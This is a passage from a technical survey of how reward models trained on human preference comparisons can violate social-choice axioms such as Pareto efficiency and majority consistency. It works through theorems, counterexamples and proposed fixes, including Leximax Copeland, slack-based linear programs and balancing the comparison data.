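Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on responses to one prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the annotators. As in the proof, the annotators were of three types with cyclic preferences: 40% ranked the themes romance, art, food; 30% ranked them food, romance, art; and 30% ranked them art, food, romance.

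One dataset contained 1,000 comparisons of descriptions drawn from these three topics. A second dataset of the same size added restaurants as a fourth topic, an approximate clone of food. The researchers converted the descriptions into numerical features with an OpenAI embedding model, trained small neural networks on them, and averaged the results of 20 runs.

With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second. With the weighted loss, the averages for all three topics were roughly the same in both datasets, and romance stayed first. The researchers took $S$ to be a cube in the space of features and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points. Because much of the cube might not correspond to any reasonable answer, they also tried a space closer to the observed responses, and romance still came first.

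The experiment shows that the effect can still occur when a neural network replaces the table of known shares and each description appears in only one comparison. But the researchers built the population to match their counterexample and asked for the topics explicitly, so the experiment doesn't establish how often clones change a real reward model. They acknowledge this and add that ordinary answers to the prompt might not fall into such distinct groups. They also suggest grouping similar responses before fitting, so that each group has more comparisons, although the result would then depend on how the developers define the groups.

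## Why restricted reward models can overrule a unanimous preference

Borda-style training respects unanimous preferences when each response's reward can be set independently. A real reward model calculates rewards from features that many responses share, so raising one response's reward also changes others. Under that restriction, a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, even with complete data.

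### Rewards built from shared features

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* studies the simplest restriction of this kind. It represents each response $a$ by a list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $x_a$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

$$r_\theta(a) = \theta \cdot x_a = \theta_1 x_{a,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{a,d},$$

where the list of weights $\theta$ is the parameter vector. A feature could measure length or politeness, but in a language model the features are typically internal numbers with no simple meaning. Each annotator has a parameter vector of their own, which the developers never observe, and ranks responses by the rewards it gives. The developers have to choose one vector for the whole group. The paper calls this problem *linear social choice*. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that alignment is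 an instance of it whenever people's utilities are linear in the features.

Some rankings are impossible under any parameter vector. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three responses and a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the responses from the highest value to the lowest, and a negative weight reverses that order. Linear rewards can therefore produce only two of the six possible rankings, and the response with value 1 never comes first. With two features and ten responses, they can produce at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

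The restriction has no effect when there are no more than $d + 1$ responses and their features are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on a line. A handful of responses to one prompt would easily meet this condition in a model with hundreds of features. But the same weights have to score the responses to every prompt, and those responses far outnumber the features, so the restriction still applies.

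Sometimes no linear reward can produce the ranking that majorities want. In an example from the 2024 paper, six specialist responses each have a value of 1 or −1 on one of three features and 0 on the other two. A seventh response, a compromise, has 1/4 on all three. Each of three annotators cares mostly about a different feature, with weights such as (1, 0.2, 0.1). Each ranks their favourite specialist first and the compromise second, so the compromise beats every other response by at least two votes to one. Yet no linear reward ranks it first, because its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights. That is always less than the largest absolute weight, which is the reward one of the specialists gets. Pairwise-majority consistency therefore does not apply here.

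### A theorem about convex losses

The main negative result of *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* is that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with most of its common alternatives, can violate unanimous preferences even when some linear reward respects them.

For each annotator who prefers $a$ to $b$, the training loss includes a term $\ell\big(r(b) - r(a)\big)$, which is meant to be large when the fitted rewards contradict the annotator. In the Bradley–Terry case, $\ell(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$. The theorem covers every loss function $\ell$ that meets two conditions:

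- Some reward gap makes the loss smaller than a tie does, or in symbols $\inf_t \ell(t) < \ell(0)$.
- The function is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

Convexity means that the curve never bends downwards, and strict convexity means that it also has no straight segments. The exponential loss meets the conditions, as does the hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred response leads by a fixed margin. By the theorem, the linear reward fitted with any such loss can violate both Pareto efficiency and pairwise-majority consistency. If no finite parameters minimise the loss, the result applies to rankings from parameters whose loss is arbitrarily close to the minimum.

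The theorem assumes conditions that favour the method. Every annotator ranks every response, so each pair has the same number of labels, and each annotator's ranking can be produced by some linear reward. The failure is therefore not caused by sparse data or by opinions that a linear reward cannot express.

### Six responses and two kinds of annotator

The proof uses three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ and a near-copy of each. With $\epsilon$ as a small positive number, their features are

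$$\begin{aligned}
a &= (2, 1), & b &= (1, 1), & c &= (0, 0),\\
a' &= (2 - \epsilon, 1), & b' &= (1 - \epsilon, 1), & c' &= (-\epsilon, \epsilon/2).
\end{aligned}$$

Two thirds of the annotators have the parameter vector (1, 3), and one third have (−1, 0). The table gives each group's own rewards for $\epsilon = 0.1$, followed by the rewards from the linear Bradley–Terry fit.

| Response | Features | Reward for two thirds | Reward for one third | Fitted reward |
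|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| $a'$ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| $b'$ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| $c'$ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups prefer $c'$ to $c$, but the fit ranks $c$ higher, so the fit isn't Pareto efficient. It also violates pairwise-majority consistency, because a linear reward can express the larger group's ranking, which agrees with the majority on every pair. With three annotators in these proportions, the Borda count would give $c'$ seven points, the same as $b'$, and $c$ four. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would therefore put $c'$ well ahead of $c$.

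To see where the fitted rewards come from, suppose first that the copies are exact, with $\epsilon = 0$. Every comparison among $a$, $b$ and $c$ then appears four times, once for each combination of original and copy. The pairs that match a response with its own copy add only a constant. The fit is therefore the same as for $a$, $b$ and $c$ alone, where the annotators split two to one in favour of $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $a$ over $c$. The loss is smallest when the gap between $a$ and $b$ equals the gap between $b$ and $c$. If each gap is $t$, the best value satisfies

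$$\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = \tfrac{4}{3},$$

which gives $t \approx 0.47$. The first feature alone already spaces the three responses evenly, so the fitted vector is about (0.47, 0).

Moving the copies slightly apart changes the fitted vector only slightly. A vector close to (0.47, 0) gives $c'$ a reward of about $-0.47\epsilon$, which is below $c$'s reward of zero. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the vector is (0.42, 0.09) and the reversal remains. It is still there at $\epsilon = 0.4$, when the copies are no longer very close, but is gone by $\epsilon = 0.5$.

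The two groups prefer $c'$ for different reasons. The larger group likes both features but values the second three times as much, so it will give up 0.1 of the first to gain 0.05 of the second. The smaller group dislikes the first feature, and $c'$ has less of it. The fitted weights reflect neither reason, because the weight on the first feature is positive and the weight on the second is close to zero.

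A linear reward could have avoided this reversal. Each group's own reward function ranks $c'$ above $c$, and so does any average of the two with positive weights. The reversal here comes from using the loss to choose among the linear rewards, whereas in the compromise example the features force a reversal.

The original proof uses (1, 1) as the larger group's vector. That vector gives $c'$ a reward of $-\epsilon/2$ and so ranks it below $c$, which would remove the unanimity that the example needs. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains an incorrect vector and that correcting it is enough to establish the theorem. The vector (1, 3) works in the example above.

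### How disagreement limits the parameters

The earlier proof of the Borda theorem set the derivative of the loss to zero for each response. With linear rewards, the corresponding condition is

$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} \Big[\sigma\big(\theta \cdot (x_a - x_b)\big) - P(a \succ b)\Big]\,(x_a - x_b) = 0,$$

where the sum runs over all pairs. This is one equation for each feature instead of one for each response, so the prediction errors for a single response no longer have to cancel out. Each pair's error also counts in proportion to the difference between the two feature vectors.

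In the six-response example, the fitted model predicts that 49% of annotators prefer $c'$ to $c$, although all of them do. That is the largest error on any of the 15 pairs. But the two responses differ by only 0.1 on one feature and 0.05 on the other, so the error has little influence on the weights.

This wouldn't matter if all annotators had the same ranking, because fitting could keep scaling up the weights until the model predicted even the closest pairs with near certainty. Disagreement prevents this scaling because when some annotators prefer $a$ to $b$ and others prefer $b$ to $a$, a very large reward gap in either direction makes the loss very large.

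Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare the resulting limit on the weights to a finite budget. In their example, a single annotator has the vector (0.5, 1), and the fitted vector must have length 1. The responses are $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-0.1, 0.1)$. The annotator's rewards for them are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, which gives the ranking $a$, $c$, $b$. Two of the three comparisons, $a$ over $b$ and $a$ over $c$, fit better with a large weight on the first feature. Only $c$ over $b$ fits better with a large weight on the second, and no vector of length 1 can separate the rewards of those two responses by more than about 0.14. The best fit is roughly (1.00, 0.06), which ranks $b$ above $c$ and so contradicts the only annotator's preference.

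Pairs that lie far apart, or that point in a common direction, therefore have the most influence on which weights are chosen within the limit. The larger example needs no explicit limit because the disagreement between the two groups already limits the weights. Weight decay and early stopping, which developers use for other reasons, also restrict the weights and could have a similar effect.

### Written principles as voters

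Unanimity becomes less likely as the number of annotators grows, so Pareto efficiency may rarely apply in a project with hundreds of them. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in methods modelled on Constitutional AI. One response may well be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, and a reward model that scores it lower ranks the pair wrongly by every standard its developers wrote down.

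They represent each principle by a direction in feature space. This relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, that some high-level concepts correspond approximately to directions in a model's internal representation. The assumption is a simplification, but it may fit a principle such as harmlessness better than it fits the whole of one person's taste.

Suppose, in a small example based on their construction, that the two features measure helpfulness and harmlessness exactly. The helpfulness principle supplies two thirds of the labels and the harmlessness principle supplies one third.

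| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | $\delta$ | $\delta$ |
| Y | 1.5 | −2 |
| Z | 1.9 | −2.8 |

X is slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless than W, and the principles disagree about every other pair. As $\delta$ shrinks, the Bradley–Terry fit approaches a weight of −0.74 on helpfulness and −0.81 on harmlessness. Because both weights are negative, X scores below W.

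The two-to-one splits explain these weights. The model matches those splits most closely when Y's reward is about 0.52 above W's and Z's is about 0.88 above W's. Only one pair of weights produces those gaps, and both weights are negative. The comparison of X with W could correct them, but X and W are so close together that it barely affects the loss.

This reversal is fragile because it occurs only if $\delta$ is below about 0.013, while the other responses differ from one another by 0.4 or more on each feature. With $\delta = 0.1$, the fit ranks X above W. In the six-response example, the reversal occurs even with much larger gaps, so how close the responses must be depends heavily on where the others lie.

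### More flexible reward functions

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that replacing the linear reward with a more flexible one does not help in general if the flexibility has a fixed limit. They first consider polynomials, which can include squares and products of the features. For any maximum degree $k$, they construct a case with two features, three annotators and $k(k+1) + 2$ responses in which the best-fitting polynomial violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise-majority consistency. That is four responses for a linear reward, eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The construction works for any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at a tie, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss.

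The second result concerns small neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise linearly. For any fixed number of units from two upwards, Pareto efficiency can fail under some finite limit on the size of the parameters. This construction also uses three annotators and two features, but the number of responses grows roughly with the cube of the number of units.

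Both proofs work the same way. The annotators agree about only one pair of responses, and the disputed responses determine the shape of the reward function so completely that it slopes in the wrong direction near that pair. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that similar failures occur in deeper networks and in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

In these results, the reward class is fixed first, and the responses are then chosen to make the guarantee fail for that class. If the responses are fixed first, a sufficiently flexible class can give each one its own score, and the guarantee for unrestricted reward models holds again. Adding capacity therefore increases the number of responses a counterexample needs, but never rules counterexamples out. Large reward models may have enough capacity to fit every comparison in their training data, but they also have to score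 responses that nobody compared.

### What richer features can and cannot fix

A reward model can also fail when two responses have the same features, because it gives them the same reward however strongly annotators prefer one of them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* separates this problem from the difficulty of fitting disagreement with a single score.

Let $\phi$ be the function that turns a response into features, and let the reward be any function of those features. Write $P$ for the true share of annotators who prefer one response to another. Write $P_\phi$ for the average of these shares over all pairs that have the same features. The paper compares the loss of a reward function $r$ with $\mathcal{L}^*$, the loss of a predictor that knows every true share. The difference splits exactly into two parts:

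$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the gap between the two rewards, and KL is the same divergence as in the policy objective, applied to the probability of each choice. The first part measures the information lost by treating different responses as identical. The second measures how far the remaining preferences are from any that a single set of scores can produce.

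The paper's example is a majority cycle in which two thirds of annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$ and $y_3$ to $y_1$. The responses have binary feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), respectively. A model that uses only the first feature must give $y_1$ and $y_3$ the same reward. A model that uses both features can give all three responses different rewards, but it cannot fit the cycle, because the log-odds of the three preferences add up to $3 \ln 2$, whereas reward gaps around any cycle must add up to zero.

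Richer features reduce the embedding loss, but the paper argues that they tend to raise the agreement cost because they expose more cycles. Its lower bound on the total has one term for each effect. In the paper's experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of features rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. The same decomposition applies to DPO.

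The name "tradeoff" can mislead. In the cycle example, the total excess loss is about 0.038 with either one feature or two, but it is all embedding loss with one and all agreement cost with two. More generally, if a richer set of features keeps all the old distinctions, the reward function can ignore the new features, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. An intermediate optimum must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the reward function. The decomposition shows that a low agreement cost is not evidence that people agree, since a model can achieve it by failing to distinguish the responses they disagree about.

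The researchers also ask whether training the features and the reward together would find a good balance. In their model, each round shifts the distribution of responses towards those with higher rewards. They prove that neither source of loss is sure to shrink from one round to the next, and that the process can settle only when all the responses in the data have equal rewards. The second finding follows largely from their update rule, which does not penalize moving away from the base policy. With such a penalty, the distribution could settle while rewards still differed.

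### Reversals in real preference data

The theorems show that reversals can happen but not how often they do. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* stresses that its results are theoretical and presents them as a way to compare methods.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear reward model reverses a group's preferences. They used a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic for deliberation. In each trial, they sampled 500 questions, turned the 2,000 question–statement pairs into vectors of 768 features with an existing sentence encoder, and fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward. On average, it reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences they counted.

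The first figure is a better measure of the restriction's effect. Since everyone ranked all four statements, an unrestricted fit would follow the Borda order for each question and reverse no unanimous preference. It could still overrule some majorities, so the 22.7% reflects both the linear restriction and Borda's ordinary behaviour. A linear reward fitted by another method, described in the next section, reversed only 0.4% of the unanimous pairs. Most of the reversals were therefore avoidable with the same features, as in the six-response example.

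The reported averages also imply that the groups of five were unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs. That share is substantial, but it would fall with larger groups. The second half of the theorem would still matter then, because pairwise-majority consistency can fail without any unanimous pairs.

The experiment kept the encoder fixed, but developers of language models usually train the reward model's internal features along with its final score. That training could separate $c'$ from $c$ in a direction that the final layer can use. The linear theorem applies once those features are fixed and does not determine which features training will produce. Neither the theorems nor the experiment shows how often a fully trained reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

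When the fitted rewards reverse a preference, they may still be nearly equal. In the six-response example, the reward for $c$ is only 0.04 higher than the reward for $c'$, and the reversals in the proofs are generally between responses that are close in feature space. If those responses are two phrasings of the same answer, the reversal matters little. But people may care about the difference between responses with similar features, as in the earlier example of two medical answers with different doses.

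## Reward-learning methods built to satisfy chosen axioms

In the six-response example, the linear Bradley–Terry fit ranked $c$ above $c'$ although every annotator preferred $c'$. Other weights on the same two features would have avoided this. Researchers have looked for better weights by changing the loss, searching directly over rankings, or changing the comparisons in the data.

### Fitting to majorities

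*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* first tries a loss that penalises disagreement with the majority on each pair, instead of disagreement with each annotator:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{maj}}(\theta) = \sum_{(a,b)\,:\,\text{a majority prefers } a \text{ to } b} \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big).$$

With the Bradley–Terry loss, this is the same as merging the labels by majority vote before fitting, except that the rewards are linear. It guarantees pairwise-majority consistency for any $\ell$ that never decreases and is smaller for some reward gap than for a tie. If some linear reward expresses the majority's ranking, scaling up its weights drives the loss on every pair towards its lowest possible value. A reward that reverses a pair has a loss of at least $\ell(0)$ on that pair, so it can't get as close to that value. In the six-response example, the fit therefore follows the larger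 group's ranking and puts $c'$ above $c$.

Pareto efficiency can still fail, and changing the loss would not help. The paper proves that any rule choosing a linear ranking based only on which option the majority prefers in each pair violates Pareto efficiency in some case.

The proof uses a larger version of the earlier example, with a compromise that no linear reward can rank first. This version has four features and eight specialist responses, each with a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The compromise has a value of 1/5 on every feature. The positive specialists, those with a value of 1, are numbered 1 to 4. Each of five annotators ranks a positive specialist first, the compromise second, the other three positive specialists next and the negative ones last. The compromise beats every other response by majority. Among the positive specialists, 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats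 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1.

The compromise can't come first, so the rule has to rank some specialist above it. For each positive specialist, the paper constructs a group of five annotators who produce exactly these majorities, none of whom ranks that specialist first.

| Specialist placed above the compromise | First choices of the five annotators |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 |
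| 3 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 |

The compromise is second on every ballot, so in the first group all five annotators prefer it to specialist 1. A rule that uses only majority directions gets the same input from all four groups and gives the same output. Ranking any positive specialist above the compromise would therefore contradict a unanimous preference in one of the groups, and ranking a negative specialist above it would contradict a unanimous preference in all four.

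Three features would not be enough for this construction. If one of the three positive specialists received no first-place votes, the other two would split them all. One of those two would then have at least half, so the compromise could not beat it by majority.

If each response can be given any score, ranking responses by the Copeland rule respects unanimous preferences, even without data on which majorities were unanimous. A linear reward function sometimes has to rank a pair of responses against the majority's preference, so ensuring that it respects unanimous preferences requires that data.

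### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto efficiency

The paper's own method uses both kinds of information. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score that can take it:

1. For every pair, record which response the majority prefers and whether everyone agrees. Calculate the Copeland scores.
2. Try the responses in descending order of Copeland score. For each one, check whether some linear reward ranks it first while respecting every unanimous preference. The first response to pass gets first place.
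3. Fill each later place in the same way, keeping the places already filled.

Each check is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. It looks for weights $\theta$ such that

$$r_\theta(a) \ge r_\theta(b) + 1$$

for every pair in which $a$ has to rank above $b$. The gap of 1 excludes nothing, because any weights that produce the right strict order can be scaled up until all the gaps are large enough.

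In the six-response example, the Copeland scores are 5 for $a$, 4 for $a'$, 3 for $b$, 2 for $b'$, 1 for $c'$ and 0 for $c$. The only unanimous preference is for $c'$ over $c$. At each step, the first response tried passes, because the larger group's own reward function produces the Copeland order. The weights (20, 60) satisfy all the constraints and give rewards of 100, 98, 80, 78, 1 and 0. This ranking requires the second feature to count more than twice as much as the first.

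The method also handles the compromise example. Specialists 1 and 2 have the highest Copeland scores after the compromise, at 6 each. In the first group, everyone prefers the compromise to specialist 1, so specialist 1 can't come first and specialist 2 does. In the second group, the specialists' roles are reversed, so specialist 1 comes first.

The method has four guarantees:

- Pareto efficiency holds because every check enforces it.
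- Pairwise-majority consistency holds because the majority's ranking, if it exists, is the Copeland order. When a linear reward can express that ranking, each response passes its check on the first try.
- Majority consistency also holds. A response that more than half the annotators rank first has the highest Copeland score, and at least one annotator's own reward function puts it first.
- Winner monotonicity means that if an annotator moves the winning response up their ranking, it still wins. The change can't help any response that might have displaced it.

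None of these protects a minority. In the six-response example, the smaller group is a third of the annotators, and the output agrees with their ranking on only one of the 15 pairs, the one on which all annotators agree. The method also violates separability. The paper gives an example in which the method ranks $a$ above $b$ for each of two groups separately but $b$ above $a$ when the groups are merged.

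These guarantees assume that each annotator's full ranking can come from some linear reward, which ensures that at least one linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption, the method may be unable to fill even the first place and so return nothing.

Annotators don't have to supply full rankings, because the method uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous. The paper suggests estimating these from a sample, or fitting a separate parameter vector to each annotator's comparisons and deriving a ranking from it. The majority preference is fairly easy to estimate when the split is clear, but unanimity is harder. If 90% of the population prefers one response to another, five random annotators will all prefer it 59% of the time, and the method would then treat that preference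 as binding.

The number of linear programs grows with the square of the number of responses and could reach about two million for 2,000 responses. The method also outputs only a ranking. The weights (20, 60) and (0.2, 3) rank the six responses identically, but the gap between $b$ and $c$ is four times the gap between $a$ and $b$ under the first and 16 times under the second. Since the policy step depends on these gaps, a developer would still have to choose them by some other standard.

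### Adding slack to a linear reward

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that a linear reward can satisfy the axioms and measure how far it falls short. They give each response $a$ an adjustment $s_a$, called slack:

$$r(a) = \theta \cdot x_a + s_a.$$

Slack makes every ranking possible. In one example, three responses have feature values 0, 1 and 2. A weight of 1 and slack of 1.001 for the middle response give rewards of 0, 2.001 and 2, so the middle response ranks first.

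Their basic linear program finds the smallest total slack that satisfies the axioms:

$$\min_{\theta,\,s}\; \sum_a |s_a| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot(x_a - x_b) + s_a - s_b \ge \eta \;\text{ for every } (a,b) \in \mathcal{P}.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ contains the preferences to enforce, and $\eta$ is the smallest reward gap that counts as satisfying one of them. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1. Otherwise, large weights could make the slack look negligible.

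If there is no majority cycle, $\mathcal{P}$ contains every majority preference, including the unanimous ones. If there is a cycle, some of its majority preferences must be left out. An early version of the program enforced only unanimous preferences whenever a cycle existed anywhere, so it could fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. The final version orders the responses from fewest majority losses to most and drops only the majority preferences that contradict this order.

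A unanimous preference always survives because the response everyone prefers has fewer majority losses and so comes earlier in the order. A Condorcet winner has no majority losses, so it comes first and keeps all its wins.

In the first section's 23-voter example, each of the three options loses one majority comparison, so they tie. If the procedure instead weights losses by size, it drops only the narrowest majority, which is 12 to 11 for A over B.

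With the slack included, the rewards satisfy Pareto efficiency, pairwise-majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and majority consistency for any set of features. This guarantee is easy to meet because slack amounts to a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. The total slack is more informative, since it indicates how much the linear part had to be corrected.

Even so, positive slack doesn't prove that linear rewards can't satisfy the axioms, because $\eta$ may be too large. A more reliable test is to check whether some non-negative weights, not all zero, make the weighted sum of the feature differences $x_a - x_b$ in $\mathcal{P}$ equal zero. A linear reward can't satisfy the constraints exactly when such weights exist. In the three-response example, ranking the middle response first, the highest-valued second and the lowest-valued last gives feature differences of −1 and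 2. Weights of 2 and 1 make their sum zero, so no linear reward produces this ranking.

### What happens when the slack is dropped

A deployed reward model can use only the linear part, because a new response has no slack of its own. The linear part alone does not guarantee any of the axioms, as the six-response example shows.

If $\eta$ is at most 0.025, no slack is needed, and the linear reward ranks the responses as the larger group does. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the solution with the least total slack uses the weights (1, 1) and a total slack of 0.15. The slack gives $c'$ a lead of 0.1 over $c$, but the linear reward alone puts $c'$ 0.05 behind, which again reverses the unanimous preference. The program allows this reversal because the constraint on $c'$ and $c$ can be met with little slack.

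Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single annotator who ranks four responses. The slack is smallest with a negative weight on their one feature, but the linear part then reverses four of the six preferences. A positive weight reverses only two. Their second program therefore also charges the linear part for every preference that it does not satisfy by itself:

$$\min_{\theta,\,s}\; \sum_a |s_a| + \rho \sum_{(a,b)\in\mathcal{P}} \max\big(0,\; \eta - \theta\cdot(x_a - x_b)\big),$$

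subject to the same constraints. The weight $\rho$ sets the importance of the linear part. With $\rho = 30$, the program picks a positive weight in the four-response example, and the total slack rises from about 3.0 to 5.0.

The second program doesn't always find the linear reward with the fewest reversals. The paper proves that a harder integer version, which adds a fixed penalty per violation, minimises the number of violations when $\rho$ is large enough. But the proof counts a preference as violated whenever its reward gap is below $\eta$, even if the order is right. In the six-response example with $\eta = 0.1$, the weights (1, 1) produce one violation, which is the reversed unanimous pair. The weights (1/3, 1) reverse no preferences but produce three violations. Both versions of the second program therefore choose (1, 1) for any $\rho$. A smaller $\eta$ would solve the problem in this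 example, and the paper's experiments used 0.00001.

For $m$ responses with $d$ features, the paper proves that the total slack in the second program is at most

$$\min\Big\{\eta\Big\lfloor\tfrac{m^2}{4}\Big\rfloor + \rho\,\eta\,|\mathcal{P}|,\;\; \big(\eta + \Delta\sqrt{d}\big)\Big\lfloor\tfrac{m^2}{4}\Big\rfloor\Big\},$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between the features of any pair in $\mathcal{P}$. The first bound comes from setting all the weights to zero and spacing the responses $\eta$ apart by slack alone. The second doesn't depend on $\rho$, so charging the linear part more cannot raise the slack without limit. In some cases the slack must be at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\lfloor m^2/4\rfloor$, which happens when the features are so close together that the weights can barely separate them.

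When $\eta$ is at most a constant divided by $m^2$, the basic program's total slack stays below a constant regardless of the number of responses. But this partly reflects the choice of units, because a smaller required gap needs less slack.

### Results on the deliberation data

For the experiment described in the previous section, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements, Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in violations over the linear Bradley–Terry fit. That figure is in percentage points. The share of enforced preferences that the linear reward reversed fell from 17.51% to 1.39%, a relative reduction of about 92%. They measured both methods without slack. The basic program, which only minimises slack, did nearly as well, at 1.59%.

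The linear part removed most of the need for slack. The total slack was about 0.002 in both programs, but it would have been up to 0.02 with every weight set to zero.

However, the paper reports violations on the same questions used for fitting and describes no test on new ones. The 500 questions supply 1,500 independent feature differences, and the programs had 768 weights to fit them. The advantage shrank when the researchers compressed the features to fewer dimensions. The table shows the share of preferences that the second program and Bradley–Terry reversed in five of the nine settings.

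| Questions | Features | All preferences: program | All preferences: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous: program | Unanimous: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 28.0% | 31.3% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 100 | 14.5% | 23.4% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| 500 | 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 500 | 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

The program had fewer violations overall in every setting, but Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences in five of the eight settings with compressed features. A likely reason is that the program penalizes reversing a three-to-two majority as much as reversing a unanimous one, while the Bradley–Terry loss counts every annotator. A developer who cares most about unanimity could set a higher penalty for reversing unanimous preferences.

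The overall comparison also favours the program because it measures agreement with majorities, which the program targets and Bradley–Terry doesn't. The researchers limited the Bradley–Terry weights to the range −1 to 1, and such limits can themselves cause reversals.

In simulations with 11 annotators, 50 responses and 25 features, the second program again had the fewest violations. Its lead over Bradley–Terry grew as the annotators' rankings became more varied.

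### Balancing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss but change the data. With linear rewards, a comparison of $a$ with $b$ depends only on the difference between their features, $x_a - x_b$. The direction of this difference determines which annotators prefer $a$, and its length determines how strongly the comparison affects the loss.

Fitting a linear reward provably satisfies Pareto efficiency on an ideal dataset, in which comparisons point in every direction equally often and all have length 1, provided that at least two annotators have different preferences. The loss must be convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at a tie. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions. If every annotator's reward function gives one response a higher reward than another, so does the fitted one, even if nobody compared those responses.

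The proof relies on symmetry. With balanced data, each annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to that annotator's vector, and a smaller angle gives a smaller loss. If $\theta$ contradicted a unanimous preference, tilting it towards the unanimously preferred direction without changing its length could reduce its angle to every annotator's vector. That would lower the loss, so $\theta$ could not have been the best fit.

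For the Bradley–Terry loss, a short calculation gives the fitted direction exactly. If $t$ is the reward gap in favour of the preferred response, the loss can be written as

$$\log(1 + e^{-t}) = -\frac{t}{2} + \log\big(2\cosh(t/2)\big).$$

The second term is the same for $t$ and $-t$, so it doesn't depend on which response the annotator chose. With balanced data, its total depends only on the length of $\theta$. The first term then determines the best direction for $\theta$, which is that of the average of the annotators' vectors after each has been scaled to length 1.

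The two groups in the six-response example have the vectors (1, 3) and (−1, 0). Scaling them to length 1 and averaging them, weighted by group size, gives a direction of about (−0.12, 0.63). This direction ranks $c'$ above $c$, as every annotator does. But the full ranking is $b'$, $b$, $a'$, $a$, $c'$, $c$, and two thirds of the annotators rank $a$ first. This violates pairwise-majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy prove that such a violation can occur under every strictly convex loss that meets the conditions above.

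They question whether that axiom is desirable here. With two groups and comparisons in every direction, it requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, even if that group has only 51% of the annotators, and to switch as soon as the other group becomes larger. The average instead shifts gradually as the group sizes change. In the example, the balanced fit agrees with the larger group on nine of the 15 pairs and with the smaller group on seven, counting the unanimous pair for both.

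Even when comparisons are spread evenly across directions, the fitted vector can tilt away from the average if the comparisons are longer in some directions than in others, because the second term of the loss then penalises large weights in those directions more heavily. Hollender and Kraiczy give a two-group example in which Pareto efficiency fails for this reason.

Developers can equalise lengths without collecting new labels by dividing each feature difference by its length before calculating the loss. In the six-response example, this step alone changes the fitted weights to about (0.27, 1.14), which reproduces the larger group's ranking. The comparison directions are still far from even, and the theorem does not cover such uneven data, so the result is specific to this example.

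Balancing directions is harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest detecting an imbalance with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. Developers could then give underrepresented comparisons more weight or collect more of them. They leave open how many comparisons this would take. Many directions in a space of several hundred features may not correspond to any realistic pair of responses. As with the clone-robust loss, the result depends on the chosen feature space, since rescaling one feature changes which datasets count as balanced.

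### Smooth losses for Copeland and Kemeny

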